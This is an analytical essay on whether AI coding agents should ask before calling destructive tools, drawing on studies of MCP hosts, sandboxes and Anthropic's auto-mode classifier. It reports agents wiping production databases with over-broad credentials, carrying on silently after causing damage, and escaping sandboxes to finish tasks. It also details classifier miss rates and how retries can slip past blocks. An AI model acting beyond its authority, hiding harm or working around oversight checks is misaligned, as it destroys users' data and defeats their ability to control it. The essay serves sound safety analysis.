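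The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own choices either, which matters for approval prompts. Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses the action, while a user at a prompt only accepts or rejects the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. For example, a developer who would never delete the company's database might well approve a tool call that deletes it.

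So the theorem supports a more demanding rule than MCP's. The ideal agent asks less as it learns, and it asks someone who can do the task. A host that prompts for every unlabelled tool will keep asking about resets, no matter how many it has already asked about.

### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page). Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. PocketOS's founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, took nine seconds to delete both the data and the backups stored with it.

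*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) is Railway's own account of the incident. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a `volumeDelete` command. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

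When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent also admitted to guessing instead of checking, and to not knowing how Railway's volumes behave across environments. These admissions are weak evidence about the cause, because a model will produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not it is accurate. Crane put more of the blame on Railway's interface, which did not require confirmation.

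The case only partly fits the cautious position. `volumeDelete` isn't undocumented in the plainest sense, since anyone can tell from its name that it deletes a volume. But the name doesn't show whether a volume belongs to the test copy or the live service, or that deletion is reversible through the website but immediate through the API. A rule about unlabelled MCP tools wouldn't have applied, because the agent sent its request from the command line. To prevent the deletion, Cursor would have had to ask for confirmation before running the command, or Railway before deleting the volume.

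Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported another case of an agent being wrong about where its action would take effect. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live environment for a test environment and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data.

In both cases the agent had enough permission to do the damage and acted on a false belief. Speed makes this worse. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person has little chance to step in once a deletion like that has begun, so the agent has to ask before it calls the tool.

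Stories like these show that L can be large, but we can't use them to estimate p, because journalists don't report the calls that went well.

### How few hosts follow the rule

Most MCP software calls tools without asking the user for approval. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, collected 1,723 programs from GitHub that connect to MCP servers. They read 50 closely to work out categories, then had a language model classify the rest from the most relevant source files. The model's labels were 98.3% accurate on the 50 programs they had labelled by hand.

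| Control over tool calls | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Holds a call until the user allows or refuses it | 37.2% |
| Has neither of the last two controls | 20.0% |

NextChat, for example, sends the model's request straight to the tool and only records it. ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user has to answer before anything runs.

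A log does little to help someone whose files are gone. Saltzer and Schroeder thought recording a breach could sometimes replace preventing it, and gave the example of a military plan, which its owners can redraw if they know someone has seen it. An enable switch is closer to a fail-safe default, at least when every tool starts switched off. But Majeed and colleagues didn't separate programs in which every tool starts off from those in which every tool starts on. A user who enables `reset_workspace` also approves all later calls at once, before seeing which workspace any of them would reset.

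The 37.2% figure includes programs with an approval step that users may have to turn on themselves. Yao and colleagues examined how 41 open-source hosts behave when freshly installed. They favoured the most popular hosts in each category and included 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through each host's source code. A second agent, from a different company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all of them.

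| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Kits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The chat program 5ire shows why the two counts measure different things. Majeed and colleagues cite it as a program that asks for approval before each call, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The most likely explanation is that users have to turn the feature on, though the two teams may have examined different versions.

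It makes sense that the kits don't require approval, since an agent working overnight may have nobody there to give it. Twelve of the 16 kits at least let the developer add an approval step. The 16 applications are harder to excuse, because people are present when many of them run.

Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts against a test server with a tool that deleted notes. Five deleted a note without asking, and the other two asked when a user was present, as the source code had suggested. The tests with hidden instructions used kits without an approval step. In those tests, one of five inexpensive models never carried out the unwanted deletion, and the other four did in about half of their runs.

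Servers seldom fill the gap, since about 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own.

### What a stricter default would change

Whether a person gets to approve a call depends on both the tool and the host, so Yao and colleagues studied pairs of one tool and one host. For example, `reset_workspace` in VS Code would be one pair, and `reset_workspace` in the coding assistant Cline would be another. For each pair, they worked out whether the default settings would require a person to approve the call. Combining the 269 destructive tools in their sample with the 25 host applications gave 6,725 pairs. They weighted each tool by the number of tools in the registry that it represented, and counted every host equally.

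They found no enforced approval in 60.7% of these pairs and calculated how three changes would affect that share. They also looked at harmless tools that a simple program had flagged as possibly destructive, for instance because the name contained a word such as "delete" or "send". The last column shows how often the user would have to answer a question about one of these harmless tools.

| Rule, for the 25 applications | Destructive: runs unapproved | Destructive: server refuses | Flagged but harmless: user asked |
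|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Under the third rule, every host applies MCP's pessimistic default. This removes most of the unapproved pairs but more than doubles the share of harmless pairs that trigger a question. Passing on servers' questions achieves little because few servers send any. The last rule is closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. It would make most destructive tools unusable in most applications, because most hosts can't show the server's question to the user. Some calls would be refused even after being approved in the host.

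These percentages are shares of tool-host pairs, not of calls. A pair counts the same whether agents make a million such calls a day or nobody has ever installed that tool in that host. Users can also change the defaults. It would therefore be wrong to claim that 60.7% of destructive calls run without approval, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

The figure also depends heavily on which hosts are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, about what one would expect if all seven prompt for approval by default. Cursor was the program in the PocketOS case, so a default prompt for MCP calls doesn't protect against an agent that reaches the same service another way.

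The 5.4% figure is also somewhat too low, because it covers only destructive tools that the simple program had flagged. With the unflagged ones included, at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 hosts would still run without approval. In either case, the remaining pairs mainly involve destructive tools that their authors labelled as safe.

### How common destructive tools are

The program's misses are themselves an argument for the cautious default. It flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues classified in full. It failed to find 131 of them in the code, which wouldn't happen to a host, because a server sends the host its full list of tools. But of the 188 it did find, 134 showed none of the signs it checked for in the name, label, description or code that handles confirmation.

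A trusting default depends on such signs, so if a search for them misses 134 of 188 destructive tools, the default will let most of those tools run. A language model that reads the whole description would surely do better than a list of verbs, but it can't detect an effect the description omits.

In those repositories, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were classified as destructive, which gives a rough base rate. Ten of the 40 repositories came from the 200 with the most GitHub stars, a much larger share than such repositories make up in the registry, and the 21% is not adjusted for this. The models that classified the tools also counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Human annotators' judgements on a separate sample suggest removing about 12% of the destructive tools, which would lower the rate to about 18%. Either way, a host that knows nothing about a tool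 should assume there is about a one in five chance that the tool can do something irreversible.

That number is high, which weighs against assuming that an unknown tool is harmless. But it isn't the p in the threshold formula, because p covers only the calls that are mistakes.

### Whether strict defaults improve the labels

The pessimistic default had been in MCP's specification for 17 months when Afsar took his sample, and 58.8% of the tools in it still had no annotations. On its face, this is evidence against the claim that strictness pushes authors to document their tools.

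But hardly any host put this pressure on tool authors. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, labelling a tool destructive made no difference. Hosts that asked the user for approval did so whatever the label, and the others ignored it. VS Code skips the question for tools marked read-only, and Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, uses the labels to decide whether to ask. An author who correctly labelled a harmless tool saved users a prompt in those two hosts and almost nowhere else. The missing labels are therefore weak evidence of how authors would respond if most hosts enforced the default.

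There is some indirect evidence that tool authors would respond. They already supply what the protocol requires. Afsar found no serious errors in the input schemas of 2,766 tools, and Shi and colleagues found every required field on all 1,856 tools in their sample. Only 160 of those 1,856 tools had the optional display title, and none had an icon. Authors also label either all of a server's tools or none, so persuading one author would usually get a whole set labeled. The median server in Afsar's sample offered eight tools.

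The same pressure also encourages false labels, because marking a tool read-only removes the prompts whether or not the tool is read-only. Some destructive tools already carry a safe label, even though the label gains their authors very little, and these account for the 5.4% that would remain unapproved. If every host honoured the labels, careless or dishonest authors would have more reason to add safe labels. A host could follow Hosmer's advice and ignore labels from servers it doesn't trust, but then an unknown author who labels a tool honestly would get no fewer prompts and have no reason to bother. The incentive works only where hosts can tell whose labels to believe.

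### When nearly everything carries a warning

The most common complaint about the cautious default is that a warning on nearly every tool gives the user no information. The pair figures can be used to check this roughly. If every host prompted users unless a tool had a safe label, they would see a prompt for about 94% of the destructive pairs and 82.6% of the flagged but harmless ones. A prompt would be only 1.14 times as likely for a destructive tool as for a flagged but harmless one. Someone who thought a tool had a 20% chance of being destructive should raise that to about 22% on seeing the prompt.

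So the complaint is correct about the prompt as a signal, and equally correct about the prompts people get today. Under current defaults, users of the 25 applications see a prompt for about 35% of destructive pairs and 32.5% of flagged but harmless ones, a ratio of 1.07. The hosts that show prompts mostly show them for everything, and the rest show almost none.

Defenders of the rule can answer that the prompt is meant to hold the call while a person reads the details, not to work as an alarm. A prompt showing that `reset_workspace` is about to run on `shared-main` can alert someone who knows what `shared-main` is, even if the last thirty prompts were harmless. This depends on people still reading the prompts by then, and approval fatigue may mean that they don't.

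In March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote on its blog that no host was showing a tool's labels in its approval prompts. A user therefore can't tell a tool that its author labelled destructive from one that its author didn't label. If the tool is labelled destructive, the user knows the kind of effect and has to decide whether they want it, but if it's unlabelled, somebody first has to find out what it does. A host could easily use a different prompt for each case, and the prompt for an unlabelled tool could link to its source code.

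There may also be fewer prompts than "nearly everything" suggests. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of online servers, at least 52.8% of tools were labelled read-only, so a host that accepted those labels wouldn't prompt the user about them. But one publisher dominates that census, and a user who installs none of its servers could face a much higher share of unlabelled tools.

Better labels would help only up to a point. Suppose again that one in a thousand calls to a destructive tool is a mistake, that a fifth of tools are destructive, and that an agent uses all its tools equally often. A host that asks the user to approve every call will ask about 5,000 questions for each mistake. A host with perfect labels, which asks only about destructive tools, will ask about 1,000. If only one call in twenty goes to a destructive tool, which may be more realistic for an agent that mostly reads files,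 the first host will ask about 20,000 questions and the second still about 1,000. Even with perfect labels, then, 999 of every 1,000 questions would be about deletions, messages and payments that the user wanted.

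## The case for trusting by default and limiting the damage

If nearly every call an agent asks the user to confirm is one the user wanted, a developer may reasonably prefer to drop the confirmations and limit the harm from the rare bad call. The Model Context Protocol blog attributes this view to developers of autonomous agents, who treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, closed-off environments that restrict what a program can access.

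Maintainers of agent toolkits often leave approval to whoever builds the application, and none of the 16 kits that Yao and colleagues examined has an approval step by default. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says its Deep Agents kit follows a "trust the LLM" model, and it tells developers to enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox. The word "trust" is slightly misleading, because skipping approval doesn't require believing that the model's commands are safe. Pi, an open-source coding agent, runs commands without asking each time, but its maintainers tell users in the safety guide to treat them as untrusted. They rely on restricting the files, credentials and network services that a bad command could reach.

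In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Pi's creator, Zechner (2025), dismisses the safeguards in other coding agents as mostly "security theater", because an agent that can read private data, run code and use the network has too many ways around them. This is a good argument about an agent that an attacker has turned against its user, but it's weaker for accidents. An agent that isn't trying to get around a permission prompt will stop at it, and a user who sees `shared-main` in the prompt may refuse. Zechner also says that everybody runs agents without prompts to get work done, but even if that's true, it shows only that prompts are unpopular.

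### Most calls do no lasting harm

The cautious case takes its base rate from a count of tools, about a fifth of which can do something destructive. But agents don't use all tools equally, and the risk per call looks much lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If one irreversible call in a thousand is a mistake (the invented rate used earlier), the chance of unwanted harm on any given call is 1 in 125,000 instead of 1 in 5,000. At $0.50 a question, asking even a perfect reviewer is then worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds $62,500.

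The 0.8% figure probably makes trusting by default look safer than it is. Anthropic also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, so the figure doesn't measure what agents do when nothing restrains them. Claude classified each call from limited context, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Many calls also do something as mild as reading a file, and the name `reset_workspace` alone suggests a greater risk than that.

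Approval prompts also defeat the purpose of long unattended work. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) describes asking Claude Code to get a new text-recognition model running on awkward hardware. The agent worked for 40 minutes in a fresh container and needed three further instructions, while he had breakfast and tinkered with other projects. If a 40-minute job needed an approval every four minutes and the user checked the screen every 20, the agent would work for four minutes out of every 20, and the job would take more than three hours. The user would spend perhaps five minutes answering questions, so nearly all of the loss would be delay, which the earlier figure of $0.50 a question leaves out.

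Such jobs were still rare at the start of 2026. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If that growth continues, delay will become a larger part of the downside of asking.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

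Containment lowers L, the possible loss in the threshold formula. Cutting L from $10,000 to $50 raises the threshold for asking a perfect reviewer from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100.

Limiting the damage suits undocumented tools particularly well because it doesn't depend on the documentation. A closed-off folder stays out of reach whether the tool's description is accurate, incomplete or missing. The host doesn't have to estimate p, and nobody has to recognise a dangerous call.

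Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives another reason to work on L. Better training has made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. The company added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent write files inside the project and blocks the network by default. Because the agent could run mostly without interruption inside the sandbox, approval prompts fell by 84%.

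A rough calculation shows when a sandbox is better than asking for approval. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, each with a possible loss of $10,000, and asking a perfect reviewer about all of them costs $5,000. If the chance of harm is 1 in 5,000 per call, the expected loss without either safeguard is $20,000. A sandbox that cuts each possible loss to $50 is better than asking if it costs less than $4,900 to set up and run. If the chance is 1 in 125,000, the expected loss is only $800, so asking about every call costs more than it saves, and the sandbox is worth having if it costs less than about $796.

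Developers have several ways to contain a tool, and each leaves something exposed if `reset_workspace` turns out to be destructive:

| Means | What it does | What a bad reset could still destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the tool in a container or virtual machine that sees only chosen folders | Anything in those folders |
| Narrow credential | Gives the tool a key that works only for `atlas-7` | All of `atlas-7` |
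| Read-only mode | Blocks every change | Nothing, but the reset can't do its job |
| Version control | Keeps earlier versions of the project's files | Unsaved changes, untracked files and databases |
| Snapshot | Copies the disk or machine before the call | Anything stored elsewhere |
| Staging | Holds changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them | Nothing in the staged folders, unless the user accepts the damage |
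| Delayed deletion | Hides deleted data and erases it later | Everything, if nobody notices in time |

Developers can also adjust these limits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The last setting would stop a reset from deleting files, but presumably not from overwriting them with older versions. Read-only modes are the simplest to reason about, but they let the agent do the least. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

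A sandbox protects against `reset_workspace` only if the tool's server runs inside it, and often it doesn't. Publishers host about half the servers in MCP's registry online, where a sandbox on the user's computer has no effect. Locally installed servers can also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic first ran them inside Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed a database or another program on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which ones to allow, as they do with any other software. So Cowork's virtual machine confines code the agent writes, but not a reset tool the user has installed.

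For a tool outside the sandbox, narrow credentials matter most. If the token in the PocketOS case had worked only in the test environment, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the live database, and nobody would have had to foresee the agent's mistake. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since begun to reassess its token permissions.

Recovering the data doesn't reduce L to zero. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage for the company and its customers.

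### A file system that can undo an agent's work

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what goes wrong when agents damage files, and built a remedy. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for letting an agent run everything without approval.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

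In 80 of the reports (28%), users had let the agent act without reviewing each step. According to Anthropic, newer Claude Code users fully auto-approve roughly 20% of sessions and the most experienced users over 40%, so 28% is about what one might expect even if approval prompts prevented nothing. The comparison is loose, because the reports cover 13 products and damage that a prompt prevented would not be reported. Still, the 80 cases are poor evidence that switching off approval causes more damage.

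The reports are better evidence about the size of the losses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so a host can't rely on it to report the harm.

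Ordinary undo tools can reverse only some of the damage. Git, the most common version-control system, doesn't track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, and the agent can delete Git's history along with the files. Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk may discard work that the user did in the meantime.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's real file system. Suppose `reset_workspace` runs inside it and deletes a folder:

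1. YoloFS marks the folder as deleted in a map that only the agent sees. The real folder stays where it is. If the tool changes a file instead, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original alone.
2. A journal records the change, and YoloFS takes a snapshot after the command. The agent then sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the deletion looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
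4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Reading a secret can't be undone in this way, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a file in a sensitive location, such as the home folder, and names the file. This trusting default still includes a prompt, but bases it on the effect rather than the tool. If `reset_workspace` unexpectedly tried to read a password file, YoloFS would ask the user about that file.

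The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted the documentation. Claude Code used the same model, Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS:

| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Agent asked the user first | Damage went through | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 held for the user's review |
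| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 commands failed to run |

Codex asked every time because its sandbox blocked the command, but it named the command without saying what damage it would do, so a user might well have agreed. The eight reversals are more impressive, since nobody had told the agent to look for trouble. But the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is much harder to notice among thousands of legitimate changes. In the three remaining cases, Claude noticed the changes and thought they were normal. In one of them, a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The researchers count all three as cases the user could correct, but no human reviewers took part, and a person might make the same mistake.

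On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time without YoloFS and 99% with it, while questions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex, using a more conventional sandbox, also averaged 0.4 questions per task and succeeded every time, so asking fewer questions doesn't require a new file system. YoloFS adds the ability to see and undo what happened inside the boundary.

### Effects that leave the sandbox

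The strongest objection to containment is that agents do much of their useful work by sending, buying and publishing, and restoring a snapshot of the user's machine doesn't undo those actions. For example, YoloFS can restore a folder that an agent deleted, but it can't recall an email that the agent sent.

Trofimov and Novikov make this precise with a model they call an effect history, which separates what happened in the world from the information the agent's software has about it. An attempt at an operation may produce an external effect, which a later compensating action may or may not neutralise. An effect survives if nothing neutralises it. A workflow ends in commit or abort, and its history is safe if the surviving effects fit that ending.

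In one example, an agent has €1,500 to book a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel.

| Event | In the model |
|---|---|
| The airline sells a non-refundable ticket | Effect e₁ occurs |
| The hotel confirms the room | Effect e₂ occurs |
| The total is €1,600, so the agent gives up the trip | The workflow aborts |
| The agent cancels the hotel | The cancellation neutralises e₂ |
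| The agent tries to cancel the flight and gets no refund | Nothing neutralises e₁, so it survives |

The user lost €900 even though every call worked as its provider intended. A sandbox around the agent would not have prevented the loss, and approval prompts might not have helped much either. Each booking was within budget on its own, so a user asked to approve the two separately would have had to add up the prices to notice the problem.

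The other case is worse because damage remains even though the undo works. An agent sends a supplier an offer, and the supplier acts on it, perhaps by ordering materials. The agent then withdraws the offer, which cancels the offer completely but leaves the supplier's action in place, because none of the agent's compensating actions can undo what the supplier did. Better cancellation tools, which might have solved the problem with the flight, would not help here. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that once an outsider has seen an effect and reacted, the only remedy would have been to control when the outsider saw it.

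### Holding back what goes out

Supporters of containment can accept this and redraw the boundary so that the agent acts freely inside the sandbox, but the host holds anything that would leave it until a person or a fixed rule has checked it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the four security principles of its agent workflows. The agent can read from GitHub through a read-only MCP server. When the agent tries to publish something, such as a proposed code change, a separate system stores the proposal instead of applying it, according to GitHub's documentation.

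This would help in both of Trofimov and Novikov's cases. With the bookings held together, the €1,600 total is visible before anyone pays, and the supplier can't act on an offer it hasn't received. It also replaces repeated interruptions with one review, so a long job can run unattended until the end.

But holding an effect can change its value or make the task impossible. A hotel room may sell out while the booking waits. An agent that negotiates for its user can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer, so Trofimov and Novikov conclude that full holding isn't possible there. They also show that a host can't release several irreversible effects on different services as a single unit. If the host pays for the flight and the hotel's system then fails, the user still ends up with an unwanted ticket. Some services let the agent avoid this with a price quote or a reservation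 that expires, but the agent has to know that the option exists.

Undocumented tools make this difficult because a host can hold outgoing effects only if it can identify which calls have them. For a program inside a sandbox, it can monitor the network connection and doesn't need a label. For a tool on someone else's server, every call goes out, and the host can't distinguish a harmless lookup from a payment. If it holds `reset_workspace`, the agent gets no result and may be unable to continue. If it lets the call through, the only limit on the damage from the user's side is what the supplied credentials allow. GitHub avoids the problem by choosing the tools and knowing in advance which ones only read. For a hosted tool with unknown effects and broad access, holding each call until a person approves it amounts to the cautious default.

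Cutting off all network access is safer, but Zechner thinks it makes an agent mostly useless. Willison, who wants people to run agents freely inside sandboxes, says controlling file access is easy but controlling network access is really hard. The usual compromise is a list of approved addresses, but approving an address allows everything the service there can do, and attackers have used an approved address to get files out of a sandbox. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox on their own to finish a task.

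Containment also takes work to maintain. When the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside. The isolation also kept companies' monitoring software from observing the agent, and administrators now get logs after the event instead of a live view. NVIDIA advises developers to supply secrets without exposing them to the agent, and to manage the sandbox's life cycle so that old code and secrets don't accumulate in it. A firm can spread that work over thousands of agents, but someone with one laptop may reasonably find the prompts less work.

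Restrictions, like prompts, can annoy people into removing them. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox suited the work poorly, for instance by blocking tests or builds while leaving the project's own files open to deletion. Some users turned the sandbox off because of repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside it. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

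## The case for judging each call instead of each tool

A prompt before every `reset_workspace` call interrupts the user whether the agent is resetting a scratch workspace it just made or one that a whole team uses. Some developers prefer to make no fixed assumption about the tool, and instead have a second language model compare each proposed call with what the user asked for and block it if the user doesn't seem to have authorised it.

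Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check blocked the call. The call was wrong only because it would have granted more access than the person requested. A label on the tool wouldn't have helped much, since granting roles is presumably what the tool is for.

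### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes the check in detail. Each call goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code allows any tool on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also follows the user's own "always allow" rules, but suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every shell command.
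2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that first answers only yes or no to whether it should block the call. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the answer is yes, the same model looks again at the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This second look can overturn the first.
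5. If the block stands, the agent gets a refusal, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

`reset_workspace` is neither on the list nor a file edit, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that call, because the job might belong to someone else.

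Auto mode began as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when someone works interactively in a terminal or VS Code. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

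The last step is now looser for unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended the run after too many blocks, since there was nobody to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier (a figure explained below), at least one of four attempts would succeed more than half the time. Attempts at the same thing are surely not independent, so the real risk is probably lower, but the old rule limited it by capping the number of blocked attempts.

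### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on three sets of calls:

| Test set | Measure | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

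The second look removes nearly all the false alarms, about 8 per 100 harmless calls, but lets through about 10 more of every 100 dangerous calls. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the quantities in the threshold formula. If a false alarm costs $1 in delay and retrying (an invented price), the second look is worthwhile when the expected harm of a call, pL, is below about $0.78. With a loss of $10,000 and a 1 in 125,000 chance of harm, pL is $0.08, so the second look is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, pL is $2, and Anthropic would do better to stop after the first look.

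The 17% is nine misses out of 52 calls, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 calls from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test is missing dangerous calls that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Employees of an AI company also work differently from most users.

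Even so, a check of this kind can be worth running at very low levels of risk, because it is cheap. Suppose a check costs one cent, 0.4% of checks raise a false alarm that costs $1, and the check catches 83% of dangerous calls. It is then worth running when pL, the chance of harm times the loss, exceeds about 1.7 cents. For a $10,000 loss, that means any chance of harm above roughly 1 in 590,000, while asking a perfect human reviewer at $0.50 a question is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 1 in 20,000. A developer who thinks calls are far too safe to justify prompts can still have good reason to check them all automatically.

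But most of the calls the classifier blocks will be harmless. If one call in 5,000 is dangerous, it blocks about 24 harmless calls for each dangerous one it stops, and about 600 if one call in 125,000 is dangerous. This is why Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent instead of ending the session. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once, and the user may never hear about it.

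### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In another, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action in the same session as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

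Better tool documentation would not solve this. Even with an exact description of what a force-push does, a classifier still has to determine whether "clean up" covers it, and two colleagues might disagree about that. The current version handles the problem with a stricter rule. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough.

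*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from April that predates many of these changes, concentrated on such cases. Its 128 requests made the user's aim clear but left the target, scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Those 93 were edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows freely, and agents often changed a system's state by editing a file when the usual command wasn't available.

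Of the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones and 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, missing the other 70.3%. On these requests, a block was therefore no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Which number to use depends on how often real users write such requests, and one like "tidy up the project" doesn't seem unusual.

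### Manual approval and auto mode compared

When Anthropic changed the default in August, it published evidence that included an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a comparison of real sessions, and tests with synthetic attacks.

To compare manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10: how bad the harm was, with 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every level of severity tested.

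These are shares of flagged sessions, and the post doesn't give the number of sessions or how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes. That could happen if, for example, the pipeline flags a session for a dangerous attempt even when the attempt was blocked.

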